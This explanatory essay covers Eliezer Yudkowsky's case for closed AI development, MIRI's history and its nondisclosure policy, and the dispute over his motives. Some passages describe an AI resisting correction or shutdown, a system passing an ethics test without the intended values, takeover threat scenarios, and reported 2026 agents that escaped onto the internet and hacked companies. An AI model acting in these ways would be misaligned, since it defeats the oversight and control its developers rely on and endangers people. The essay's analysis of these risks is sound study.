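# Eliezer Yudkowsky on closed AI development, and the dispute over his motives

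## Who Yudkowsky is and what "closed" means

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for more than twenty years that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. He never went to high school or college. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog about human reasoning where much of the argument over AI risk still takes place. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argues for the claim in its title.

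Yudkowsky has given two pieces of advice that people often treat as one. For years he said that researchers should not publish or release work leading to very powerful AI. Since 2023 he has said that nobody should do that work at all. Opponents of either position tend to argue with him by name. The AI start-up Mechanize did so in a reply to its critics, which a LessWrong user reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The essay complains that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer, but grants that it has a "central figure", Yudkowsky.

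### From building AI to warning against it

MIRI began with nearly the opposite of its present aim. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Malo Bourgon, now MIRI's chief executive, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky examined that assumption, decided he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the institute toward making such a system safe. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose in tax filings up to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" seems slightly at odds with the founders' original goal,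 but the filings cover years both before and after Yudkowsky changed his mind.

From 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built an audience, through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It took its present name in 2013 and focused on mathematical research into how an ideal reasoning system would work. In 2017 it added a programme that involved more engineering, and the following year it stopped publishing most of its results by default. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 push had "largely failed". On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", which started from the premise that humanity would not solve the alignment problem in time. The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but the passages quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) read as serious.

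The public reaction to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, changed the strategy again. Bourgon reports that policymakers and ordinary readers took the danger seriously, which MIRI's staff had not expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At the same time, the staff had lost most of their remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution soon enough. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed "broad public communication and policy change" as the top priority. In its appeal to donors at the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, alongside a team working on international agreements and a small remnant of the old technical research.

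Yudkowsky described his new role to Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*: "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening."

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, unlike a program that can only play chess. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, for a reason he gave at least as early as *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He argued there that the village idiot and Einstein, whom people usually picture at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, are almost the same point when measured against all the ways a mind could be built. Their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, and a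 chimpanzee could not tell the two people apart. If that is right, an AI system that improves steadily will cross the whole human range quickly and keep going, with no natural reason to pause at the level of a good scientist.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an introduction that Yudkowsky wrote with five colleagues, uses the board game Go to support the same claim. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This is real evidence, but Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and much intellectual work has neither. Yudkowsky and his colleagues also expect early systems to be superhuman at some tasks and below human level at others, which blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence in practice. The exact position of that line matters little to Yudkowsky, since he thinks that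 whoever builds AGI will soon have superintelligence.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. *The Problem* divides it into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. It treats inner alignment as the more basic difficulty because developers don't write a modern AI's goals by hand. They adjust an enormous network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they have no reliable way to check which aims this has produced, since a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is meant to detect.

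The argument that a wrong aim would be lethal depends on how relentlessly an AI would pursue it. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, yet it plays to win whatever its opponent does. A far more general system with a long-range goal would be more likely to reach that goal if it kept running, nobody altered it and it controlled more resources. Attempts to correct it or switch it off would therefore be obstacles to its goal. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively, a far more confident forecast than most worried researchers make. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer whom *The Problem* quotes in support, has given figures of 10% and of more than 50%.

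Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more powerful, as distinct from work that makes them safer. The distinction is fairly clear when a company trains a bigger model, but much less clear for theory. A safety engineer needs to know how a general reasoning system should represent its goals, but a careless rival might be able to use that knowledge too. MIRI made its alignment research closed by default because it feared speeding up progress toward superintelligence, according to an employee replying to a critic under the institute's 2025 fundraising appeal.

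### What a laboratory can close

"Closed" can describe several different decisions. An idea, such as the knowledge that a certain approach works, is the hardest thing to keep secret, because it can spread through a conversation at a party or an employee who changes jobs. A paper reveals more, because it describes a method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Releasing the code also saves them from writing the software themselves.

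Weights are the numbers that training produces, often at a cost of many millions of dollars, and they are in effect the finished model. If a developer publishes them (a release with "open weights"), anyone with suitable computers can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. A more limited form of release is access, where the public uses the model through a website or a paid connection while the weights stay on the developer's own machines. The developer can then watch for abuse and cut off users. It can also withdraw access later, but it can't recall an idea it has published or a file that thousands of people have copied.

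A company can also be open or closed about risk, including what a model can do, how it behaved in safety tests, and what went wrong. This information mostly helps outsiders judge a laboratory, whereas papers, code and weights help them compete with it. The two kinds of information overlap somewhat, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability can give clues about how to reproduce it. Still, a company can be secretive about its methods and frank about its accidents, or the other way round.

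In spring 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, shared some things about its model Mythos and withheld others, so calling it "open" or "closed" about Mythos isn't useful without specifying what was shared. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, the company had by March stumbled on hacking ability in Mythos of a kind usually limited to nation states. Anthropic kept the weights private and withheld the model from general use, but gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI (June 2026) reviews this programme, Project Glasswing, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Anthropic also announced the hacking ability publicly and gave it as the reason for the restriction.

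In the same anniversary post, Yudkowsky and his co-authors criticise OpenAI for keeping quiet about its agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They write that the agents got onto the internet in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. They say OpenAI did not disclose even part of this until the end of July, and that in August the facts turned out to be much worse than its first announcements had implied. This criticism is consistent with Yudkowsky's position as the best-known advocate of closed AI research. He uses "closure" to mean an organisation's ability to keep its ideas, code and models from spreading, by default, and does not include hiding accidents.

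### Closing, withholding and banning

People also confuse what the secrecy is for. Yudkowsky and MIRI have at different times supported building AGI carefully in a closed project, withholding safety research, and banning AGI development altogether. Critics sometimes argue against one of these positions and believe they have answered another.

The careful closed project appears in a strategy summary that MIRI shared in 2017. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes it at length in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a 2017 document that MIRI released in 2022. The plan was roughly for some group to build an aligned AGI behind closed doors, with the bare minimum of abilities, and use it for a small set of engineering tasks that would end the danger from everyone else's AGI. Humanity could then take its time over the harder questions about its future.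 The group would need closure, strong operational security, or opsec (protection of code and knowledge against theft and leaks), trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, and a large enough lead over its rivals to spend time on safety. MIRI added that it knew of no existing project that met all these conditions.

Withholding means that a research group keeps its own results internal in case they help others build something dangerous. It requires no treaty or lead over a rival, and the group need not be building AGI. A researcher could sensibly withhold a result while thinking that the closed project is a fantasy and a ban is unenforceable. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the work, which is what the critic who commented on MIRI's fundraising appeal objected to.

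The ban is the newest position. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models. MIRI's draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances but leave present, safe applications in use. The halt is not meant to be permanent. Bourgon writes that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer people to raise their own intelligence first and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

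The ban is far removed from the closed project, as became plain in September 2025. MIRI (2025) considered a world about as closed as development could get, in which a single project under tight international controls did all frontier AI development and every other effort was illegal. It concluded, "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die." In May 2026 MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. The accusation that Yudkowsky wants a secret super-laboratory is therefore some years out of date. Whether the old plan was ever a good one is a fair but separate question.

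A ban would in one respect require more openness than exists now, because governments would need to check that no rival was training a forbidden model. A country that hid its data centres would defeat the treaty, even though hiding them would be good operational security. MIRI's governance team therefore studies how inspectors might monitor AI chips and verify what they are being used for.

### The two disputes

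One dispute is about whether secrecy is wise. If publication mostly helps careless developers catch up, each paper or released model makes the situation a little worse. But secrecy does harm if it mostly stops outsiders from finding mistakes or leaves a handful of companies with unchecked power. The answer may well differ between a training method, a set of weights and an accident report. It also depends on facts such as how quickly rivals rediscover an unpublished idea.

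The other dispute is about Yudkowsky himself. He works for an organisation that is funded by donations and now exists largely to raise an alarm about AI, and his public standing rests on the same alarm. Some critics conclude that his advice deserves little weight. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* treats him as the main person to argue against, but discounting his advice because of his motives requires separate evidence about his incentives and what he believed before he had them. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, written for the *Guardian*, points out that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but allows that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. He also warns the book's readers against motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it suits the reasoner, since they have their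 own reasons for preferring to hear that nothing is wrong.

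## Yudkowsky's case for closed development

Yudkowsky's argument for closure is mostly about time. He expects laboratories to be able to build an AGI that kills everyone some time before anyone can build one that does useful work safely. The first group to build an AGI will have to spend months or years with a machine that they can't yet use safely and mustn't let anyone copy. Every leak, paper or released model helps other groups reach the same point sooner, and he thinks one careless group is enough to end the world.

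Yudkowsky made his case for closed development at greatest length in *Six Dimensions*, a 2017 document that MIRI published on 30 May 2022. He added to it in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of an online chat he held in early September 2021 with invited, mostly anonymous participants. Rob Bensinger, who posted *Six Dimensions*, said MIRI staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a rewrite they were happy with, so they published the draft almost unchanged. Although the essay is a case for secrecy, it is about how to run a laboratory and would not help anyone build an AGI. MIRI had also come to think by then that franker discussion improved humanity's chances.

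### The dangerous interval

In 2017 Yudkowsky assumed that the developers of MIRI's proposed closed project would have an AGI for at least a year before they could trust it to stop other people's AGIs. During that year, in his scenario, anyone who had the code could remove the safeguards, sacrifice transparency for power, run the AGI at full capacity and destroy the world immediately.

By 2021 Yudkowsky had a more concrete picture of AGI. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. He therefore imagined an AGI that its owner could strengthen simply by adding computers, and "an extended period" in which making it powerful enough would kill everyone. In that scenario, thieves could rerun the stolen code with larger limits without understanding the design.

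This argument depends on safety taking a long time. MIRI wrote in its 2017 strategy summary that it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them without "long, multi-year delays". Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, developers mainly lack knowledge of which simple methods really work, and a bigger budget won't necessarily produce it faster. He said in 2021 that more money for alignment tended to produce more low-quality work.

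Several participants in the 2021 discussion thought there might be a quicker way. One proposed confining AI to well-specified problems and letting it act only when people understood why the action was good. Yudkowsky answered that an AI weak enough for people to check would be too weak to stop the next group. When a participant suggested using such AI to speed up ordinary engineering step by step, Yudkowsky replied that China would use code stolen from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to end the world "50 years of natural R&D time" before the slow method was ready.

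Steve Omohundro, the only other participant who appears under his own name, was more optimistic still. He wanted computers that would refuse to run any AI software without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stayed within set limits. He estimated that arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds takes about twice as much computation, and said that formal proofs were perhaps five times as long as the informal arguments they replaced. Yudkowsky objected that rounding errors were never the danger, and that a proof about the numbers inside a network does not show what the network is trying to do in the outside world.

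If safety added only a factor of two, the dangerous interval might shrink to a few months, and much of the case for secrecy would disappear. Neither man had the evidence to settle the disagreement. Omohundro could point to proofs about cryptographic software and compilers but to none about the aims of a learned system, and Yudkowsky's figure of fifty years was a guess.

### What an adequate project would need

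Yudkowsky's six dimensions are what a project would need to survive the interval. Trustworthy command means that the people with legal and practical control of the system, including the board, understand the danger. Closure and opsec are separate requirements. A commitment to the common good must cover everyone alive now and humanity's long-term future. An alignment mindset requires at least one person who can invent deep new safety measures and has the authority to impose them, among colleagues who all expect the work to be very hard and very dangerous. (Yudkowsky also remarks that a good project must trust him or Soares.) Lastly, the project needs the computing power, talent and unpublished insight to stay at least a year ahead of less careful competitors.

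Someone asked Yudkowsky what minimal, adequate and good performance would look like, so he graded each requirement that way. He said he tended to divide projects only into adequate and inadequate ones. His grades for closure, opsec and resources are roughly as follows.

| | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas secret. A researcher can avoid publishing, at a moderate personal cost. | People who understand the reasons for secrecy work in a closed unit, with the leaders' approval. | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need to know. |
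| Opsec | Strangers can't wander through the building. | An amateur thief would fail. The project encrypts its material, and members of the closed unit sign confidentiality agreements. | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. Staff pass clearance-style screening, and the code runs on guarded machines cut off from outside networks. |
| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more. | It can reach a chosen goal a year or more ahead of most of the field. | It has a two-year lead over everyone, and rivals could not obviously catch up by trying. |

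The lowest grade for closure fairly describes a decent academic department. Nobody forces its researchers to publish, but somebody always points out that another group will probably have the same idea in six months, so anyone who holds back looks conceited. Yudkowsky counts even the middle grade, a closed unit inside an open organisation, as a failure, because the unit still depends on the goodwill of people who don't see the point of it.

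Yudkowsky was wary of anything above "adequate". He thought military-grade security would be excellent in itself, but doubted that a project could get it without handing control to an institution he would not trust with an AGI. He put a single worldwide project with ten or more extra years for alignment in a separate category, "unrealistic", and warned people not to try to create one because governments would end up in charge. The project he had in mind was closer to a private laboratory well ahead of its competitors. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate on resources, but that it published too much.

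If a tightly closed project merges with a looser one, the merged project is only as closed as the looser one was. Security is also no use if the owners give the code away, so Yudkowsky wanted a board that would not object if the technical leaders kept a means of erasing the disks in case the board suddenly decided to open-source the system. This follows from his premises, but it gives a few engineers a lot of power and makes everyone's survival depend on their trustworthiness.

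### The lead as a budget

Closed development preserves a project's lead, and the project uses that lead to do safety work. In the following example, the two-year lead and the 10% figure come from Yudkowsky, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a project reaches the dangerous stage in month 0, and its nearest rival, working alone, would get there in month 24. The project needs 18 months to make its system safe. If nothing leaks, it finishes six months before the rival reaches the dangerous stage.

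Now suppose the project's main ideas leak in month 6, when the rival still has 18 months of work ahead. Yudkowsky expected that leaked ideas and lessons would let someone build an unsafe version with 10% of the labour, and in less time. If the rival's remaining time also falls to a tenth, it needs 1.8 more months and finishes shortly before month 8. At that point, the careful project still has about ten months of safety work left. The table repeats this calculation for easier and harder safety problems.

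| Safety work needed | No leak (rival arrives in month 24) | Leak in month 6 (rival arrives around month 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Finishes 18 months ahead | Finishes about 2 months ahead |
| 18 months | Finishes 6 months ahead | About 10 months too late |
| 30 months | 6 months too late | About 22 months too late |

Closure changes the outcome only when safety work takes between about 8 and 24 months, as in the middle row. If the work takes less time, a leak of this kind does no harm. If it takes longer, the project loses the race even with perfect secrecy.

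Cutting the labour to a tenth rarely cuts the time to a tenth, so the example probably overstates how much time the leak would save. But in the middle row, the rival overtakes the project even if the leak saves it only slightly more than a third of its remaining 18 months. Yudkowsky gave no measurements to support his 10% figure, but a leak would help the rival by showing which approach works and which expensive dead ends to skip. The example also treats the 18 months as fixed. If closure shuts out people who would have caught mistakes, safety work takes longer, and a six-month delay uses up the entire margin.

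By 2021 Yudkowsky thought that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group from building an unaligned one "3 months or 2 years later". When a participant asked whether his grim outlook came from technical or social difficulties, he answered, "Technical difficulties." In 2017 closure had been part of a plan that might work. He still asked for it in 2021, but mainly to preserve the chance of benefiting from good luck. He was waiting for what he called a miracle, an unexpected discovery that made alignment feasible. He expected that even a miracle would take time to put into practice, so only a project that already had a lead could use it.

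### More holders, more risk

When the leading developer loses its lead, more groups also get the system. In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind would build AGI first and another group would follow about a year later. He could imagine that group holding back too if it was Anthropic. After about two years, the technology would reach Facebook's AI researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from other agencies. In another of his scenarios, the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all steal the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies, and everybody dies.

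A second illustration shows why he worries so much about the number of holders. If each of n holders independently has a probability p of running the system unsafely, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one runs it unsafely is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2, this chance is 20% for one holder, 59% for four and 89% for ten, even though each holder's own risk stays at 20%.

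The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each holder's chance is 20% whatever the others do. Holders read the same news, and if one of them publicly demonstrated how dangerous the system was, the rest might all hold back. In the extreme case where they all decide alike, the risk stays at 20% however many there are. Competition, however, raises the risk. Yudkowsky expected builders who feared an arms race to move too fast, and if having rivals raised each holder's chance from 20% to 30%, the risk with four holders would be 76% instead of 59%.

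Holders also differ in how careful they are, so the number of holders is a poor guide to the danger. Suppose three cautious laboratories each have a 5% chance of running the system unsafely and a fourth group has a 50% chance. The chance that at least one does so is 57%, but it would be 14% without the fourth group. This is close to what Yudkowsky feared, since he wrote that the first three factions might refrain and "the 4th party will go for it". Closure helps most when it keeps the system from the least careful people who would otherwise get it.

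One participant thought the danger would fade because nobody wants an unaligned AGI, only the benefits of automation, which someone could supply safely. Yudkowsky replied that plenty of developers would be eager to build what he regarded as an unaligned AGI because they found it exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy the world. So the risk can be high without any malice, as long as people disagree about what is safe.

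The formula counts reckless runs, but a reckless run might not kill everyone. One commenter on the transcript doubted that France, China or Facebook could bring about a takeover with a merely superhuman AGI, since Russia has thousands of geniuses and an army and could not conquer the world. Another answered that the conquistadors subdued populations thousands of times their size while fighting one another, largely by getting local warriors to obey them. The first replied that this was a special case, because isolation had given one side a huge technical advantage, and that today it is hard to get so far ahead or to keep big projects secret. If so, takeover is less likely, but a two-year closed lead is also harder to achieve. A lower p also only makes the risk accumulate more slowly. If each of ten independent holders has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the chance that at least one run ends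 in disaster is still about 40%.

### The timeline commons

In the 2021 discussion Yudkowsky also explained why researchers publish despite the reasons for secrecy. He described the time left before AGI as a common resource, like a pasture that many farmers share. A researcher who publishes a useful result uses up some of that time for everyone but keeps the credit. MIRI prefaced the transcript with Soares's estimate that there was about an 85% chance of AGI by 2070, so neither man thought there was much time to spare.

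Yudkowsky ranked the ways a laboratory can handle a result by how much they disclose. It can keep the result quiet, announce and demonstrate it, publish a paper explaining how to get it, release the code, or release the model itself. He argued that each further level of disclosure shortens the time left before advanced AI arrives. Even an unexplained demonstration helps rivals, because once they know that something is possible, they can put people to work on finding out how. Unfortunately, in his view, each level also brings the researcher more prestige inside and outside the laboratory.

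He concluded that researchers burn the commons to earn "status and higher salaries". He offered no data for this, only a general view of human nature that nearly everyone will help destroy the world if they have to do so to have nice things. His explanation is at least plausible for academics, since publications count toward jobs and promotion. But researchers also publish because they want others to check their work or because they believe that knowledge belongs to everyone, and his account leaves these reasons out. It is also a claim about motive, like those his critics make about him. Even if it is true, it explains only why researchers publish. The case that publishing does harm has to rest on the dangerous interval and the number of holders.

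Yudkowsky proposed a fairly modest remedy. He thought it futile to ask everyone to act against their own interests, so he wanted laboratories to change what they rewarded. He wanted DeepMind researchers to be able to explore interesting ideas, publish nothing, and still earn credit toward pay and promotion. One participant pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI already kept some results private, so researchers already seemed free not to publish. But Yudkowsky was asking for more than permission. Permission is of little practical use to a researcher who must use up years of goodwill to keep a discovery quiet and then watches colleagues get promoted.

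Yudkowsky also acknowledged a personal stake. He had a few machine-learning ideas that he would test only in a closed project, and he would have liked to work with, say, five people at Anthropic, sealed off from the rest of the company. But Anthropic seemed to him like "a package deal". He was warier of OpenAI because of its founding commitment to openness, and joked that he would reconsider if it renamed itself ClosedAI and fired everyone who believed in the original mission. He said his wish for DeepMind was separate from this personal interest, and that he would want it even if a truck were to run him over the next day.

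### Closing before it looks necessary

Yudkowsky thinks that a laboratory's plan to stay open for now and stop publishing once AGI is near would fail. If the developers wait until the last months, when the system is obviously going to scale to AGI, nearly all the prerequisites will already be public. A competitor would then need perhaps three more months, and so would the one after that. In terms of the lead-time example, such a laboratory starts with a lead of 3 months when it needs 18.

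Years before AGI, nobody can tell which results will matter, so a laboratory that closes its research early will hide a lot of harmless work along with the dangerous part. In Yudkowsky's argument, this loss is acceptable because publishing the wrong result could kill everyone. A reader who thinks that outcome very unlikely, or expects AGI to be far off, has much less reason to accept the loss.

He also doubted that a company could keep a secret that all its staff knew. He imagined 150 people who knew the key ideas, plus system administrators with access to the code and models. Some of the 150 would chat cheerfully over a beer with outsiders present, and people "of questionable allegiances" would copy the files once things visibly started to go wrong. The formula for many holders applies here as well. If each of 150 people had an independent 1% chance of letting the secret out in a given year,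 the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. With five people it would be about 5%. (The 1% is again invented.)

Yudkowsky therefore insisted on need-to-know partitions. He proposed that DeepMind let accomplished researchers who would "rather not destroy the world" form small groups and keep their work secret even from the rest of the company. The groups might report only to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. These partitions would do little about a researcher who resigns and starts a competing firm.

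Yudkowsky considered other ways of gaining time in the same conversation and liked them less. When a participant asked about stirring up public fear to make all AI projects harder to run, he expected this to delay AGI by between three months and two years and lose a great deal of goodwill. He also worried that officials would respond to the fear by demanding that the government build its own AGI first. He was unsure whether anyone should invite more attention from the national security agencies, although he could imagine them explaining to their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He thought people could at least try to persuade the existing laboratories to go closed, and to coordinate if more than one of them reached AGI.

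### From open source to closure

Yudkowsky at first favoured open development. On 1 January 2000, in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) announced a plan to reach the Singularity, the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, through open-source AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that volunteers around the world help write the core of a self-improving AI, because no single project could afford that much labour. He called open source "a force multiplier". At the time he feared a catastrophic war fought with nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, and he thought AI had to arrive first, ideally by 2005 and at the latest by about 2010. He already cared about which technology came first, but then he wanted AI to arrive sooner, and publication would speed it up.

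Yudkowsky soon moved from an open-source plan to a private team. In a note added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he wrote that the institute did not currently plan to develop AI by open-source methods. His reason had little to do with safety. He now thought a private team might manage with fewer resources than he had expected, and he kept the open-source strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder. In April 2001, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed mailing-list readers to recent discussions of an open-source AI and quoted Adrian Tymes, who told Yudkowsky that publishing enough detail for somebody else to build the system was "a practical prerequisite" to building it at all.

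Yudkowsky (2008) made the safety argument in a chapter, in draft by August 2006, for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only one capable group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. Relying on a majority is fine when a lone defector can do only limited damage. But if any single AI can cause a global catastrophe, he argued, one eventually will, just as dealing cards from a deck eventually turns up the ace of clubs. This is the many-holders argument without the formula. He concluded that the first AI powerful enough to decide the outcome had to be safe. At this stage his argument was about who would build that AI first, and secrecy was at most a way to make sure a safe one came first.

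He soon applied the argument to particular pieces of code. Eurisko was a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own rules, and its creator, Douglas Lenat, never released the source code. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had imagined a thousand programmers playing with Eurisko if they could get the code, a prospect he plainly liked. But when LessWrong users discussed rebuilding the program in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a commenter whom the replies address as Eliezer was glad that Lenat had kept it private. The commenter wrote that such work led to AGI but not to friendly AGI. Other users ridiculed this as security by obscurity. By January 2010, Yudkowsky was saying that the understanding needed to build a safe AI had to stay within a group small enough to contain no defector, because anyone else who learned it could quickly build a simpler and deadly version. The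 10% claim of 2017 is a numerical version of much the same idea.

Yudkowsky had fully reversed his view of openness by 2010 at the latest, and his main argument has changed little since then. The 2017 document added the detailed requirements and the year-long interval, and the 2021 discussion added the account of researchers' incentives.

The same reasoning applies especially strongly to open weights, because a released model is the top step of Yudkowsky's ladder, where almost any number of people can hold it. His later comments on openness in general are consistent with his earlier view. In an undated remark collected by Quotewise, which must postdate ChatGPT's release because he mentions it, he said that OpenAI's founders had wrongly worried about "secret elites" getting AI. He said the real problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing", and that opening everything up does not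 solve it.

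## What MIRI withheld, and why Yudkowsky now asks for a halt

MIRI followed much of Yudkowsky's advice. In November 2018 the institute announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in *2018 Update*, which he wrote with help from several colleagues. He warned readers that he was describing his own beliefs and wasn't trying to give an argument that would lead any rational person to the same decision.

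The policy mainly protected a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017, using ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Nearly all modern AI depends on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers. MIRI was looking for another foundation, about as general, that would let people see what a system was doing and aim it properly. Soares said the staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic, but he kept the technical details private.

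### Soares's reasons

MIRI was after what Soares called "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a good student can now handle. This kind of progress is hard to confine to safety, because someone who understands how a mind pursues goals may also see how to build a more powerful one.

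Soares used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate how MIRI's insights might turn out. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single value. For example, if a quantity lies between 1.9 and 2.1, the computer reports that its square root lies between 1.378 and 1.450. The bounds let people judge how far to trust an answer, but they don't speed up the calculation, so they would not help anyone train a bigger AI system. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, the institute should spread them as widely as possible.

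Probability theory is a more worrying comparison. It can't recognise pictures of cats by itself, and a programmer can build a system that does without thinking much about probability. But the people who invented machine learning relied on it heavily, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. A theory of alignment might contribute to capabilities research in the same indirect way, five or ten years after publication. Soares saw no reliable way to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI had found, so he favoured long delays.

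He admitted that this danger mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone's designs. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it was near. In hindsight the worry looks somewhat overdone, because the companies that built the powerful systems of the following years used gradient descent on an enormous scale, the method MIRI hoped to replace.

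The fear of helping capabilities research had also begun to interfere with MIRI's work. Soares reported that he and other researchers flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through, and thinking them through took a lot of effort. MIRI tried holding retreats and setting aside rooms where everyone understood that nothing would get out without a slow and irritating approval process. People said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. The policy extended this arrangement to most of the institute, so that researchers could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety later, before telling the world. The evidence for the benefit is thin because it consists of reports from people who already feared leaks, and a group without that fear might gain nothing from the same arrangement.

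Soares also expected secrecy to save time. Writing for a wide audience is slow, and MIRI thought it was in a hurry. He pointed to start-up founders who find it easier to concentrate in "stealth mode", though he counted better concentration as only a minor benefit.

Soares also didn't think outsiders were missing much. He regarded MIRI's current work as comparable, at best, to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuitions about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those intuitions into a few equations, and most scientists could reasonably skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Even MIRI's finished theories had no practical use for machine-learning researchers. One of them was logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

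The same research can be both too dangerous to publish and too useless to be worth publishing, because an idea that helps no engineer today may start a productive line of research ten years later. But together, these two claims justify withholding almost anything, since a result that looks powerful may be dangerous and nobody needs one that looks weak. An outsider would struggle to name a result that MIRI should have published under this reasoning, apart from the few that its own staff judged helpful to safety.

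Soares listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and to try them out through collaborations. Other alignment researchers would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights and would give it less feedback. Donors would have trouble deciding whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also create social difficulties and administrative work. Soares planned to offset the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to affect MIRI more or less in full. MIRI had avoided the policy in earlier years because of these drawbacks, and could now accept them partly because it was less short of money.

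Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the move was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences.

### Two years of closed research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. The results are hard to interpret because he could not say whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments.

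In 2018 Soares expected secrecy to bring "a significant net speed-up" in research. Two years later he was abandoning the programme, partly because it was moving too slowly. This reflects badly on the policy, but it doesn't prove that openness would have worked better. The problem may have been intractable either way, and MIRI's leaders were just as gloomy about most of the alignment proposals that other groups had published. No similar team worked on the same problem in public, so the two approaches can't be properly compared.

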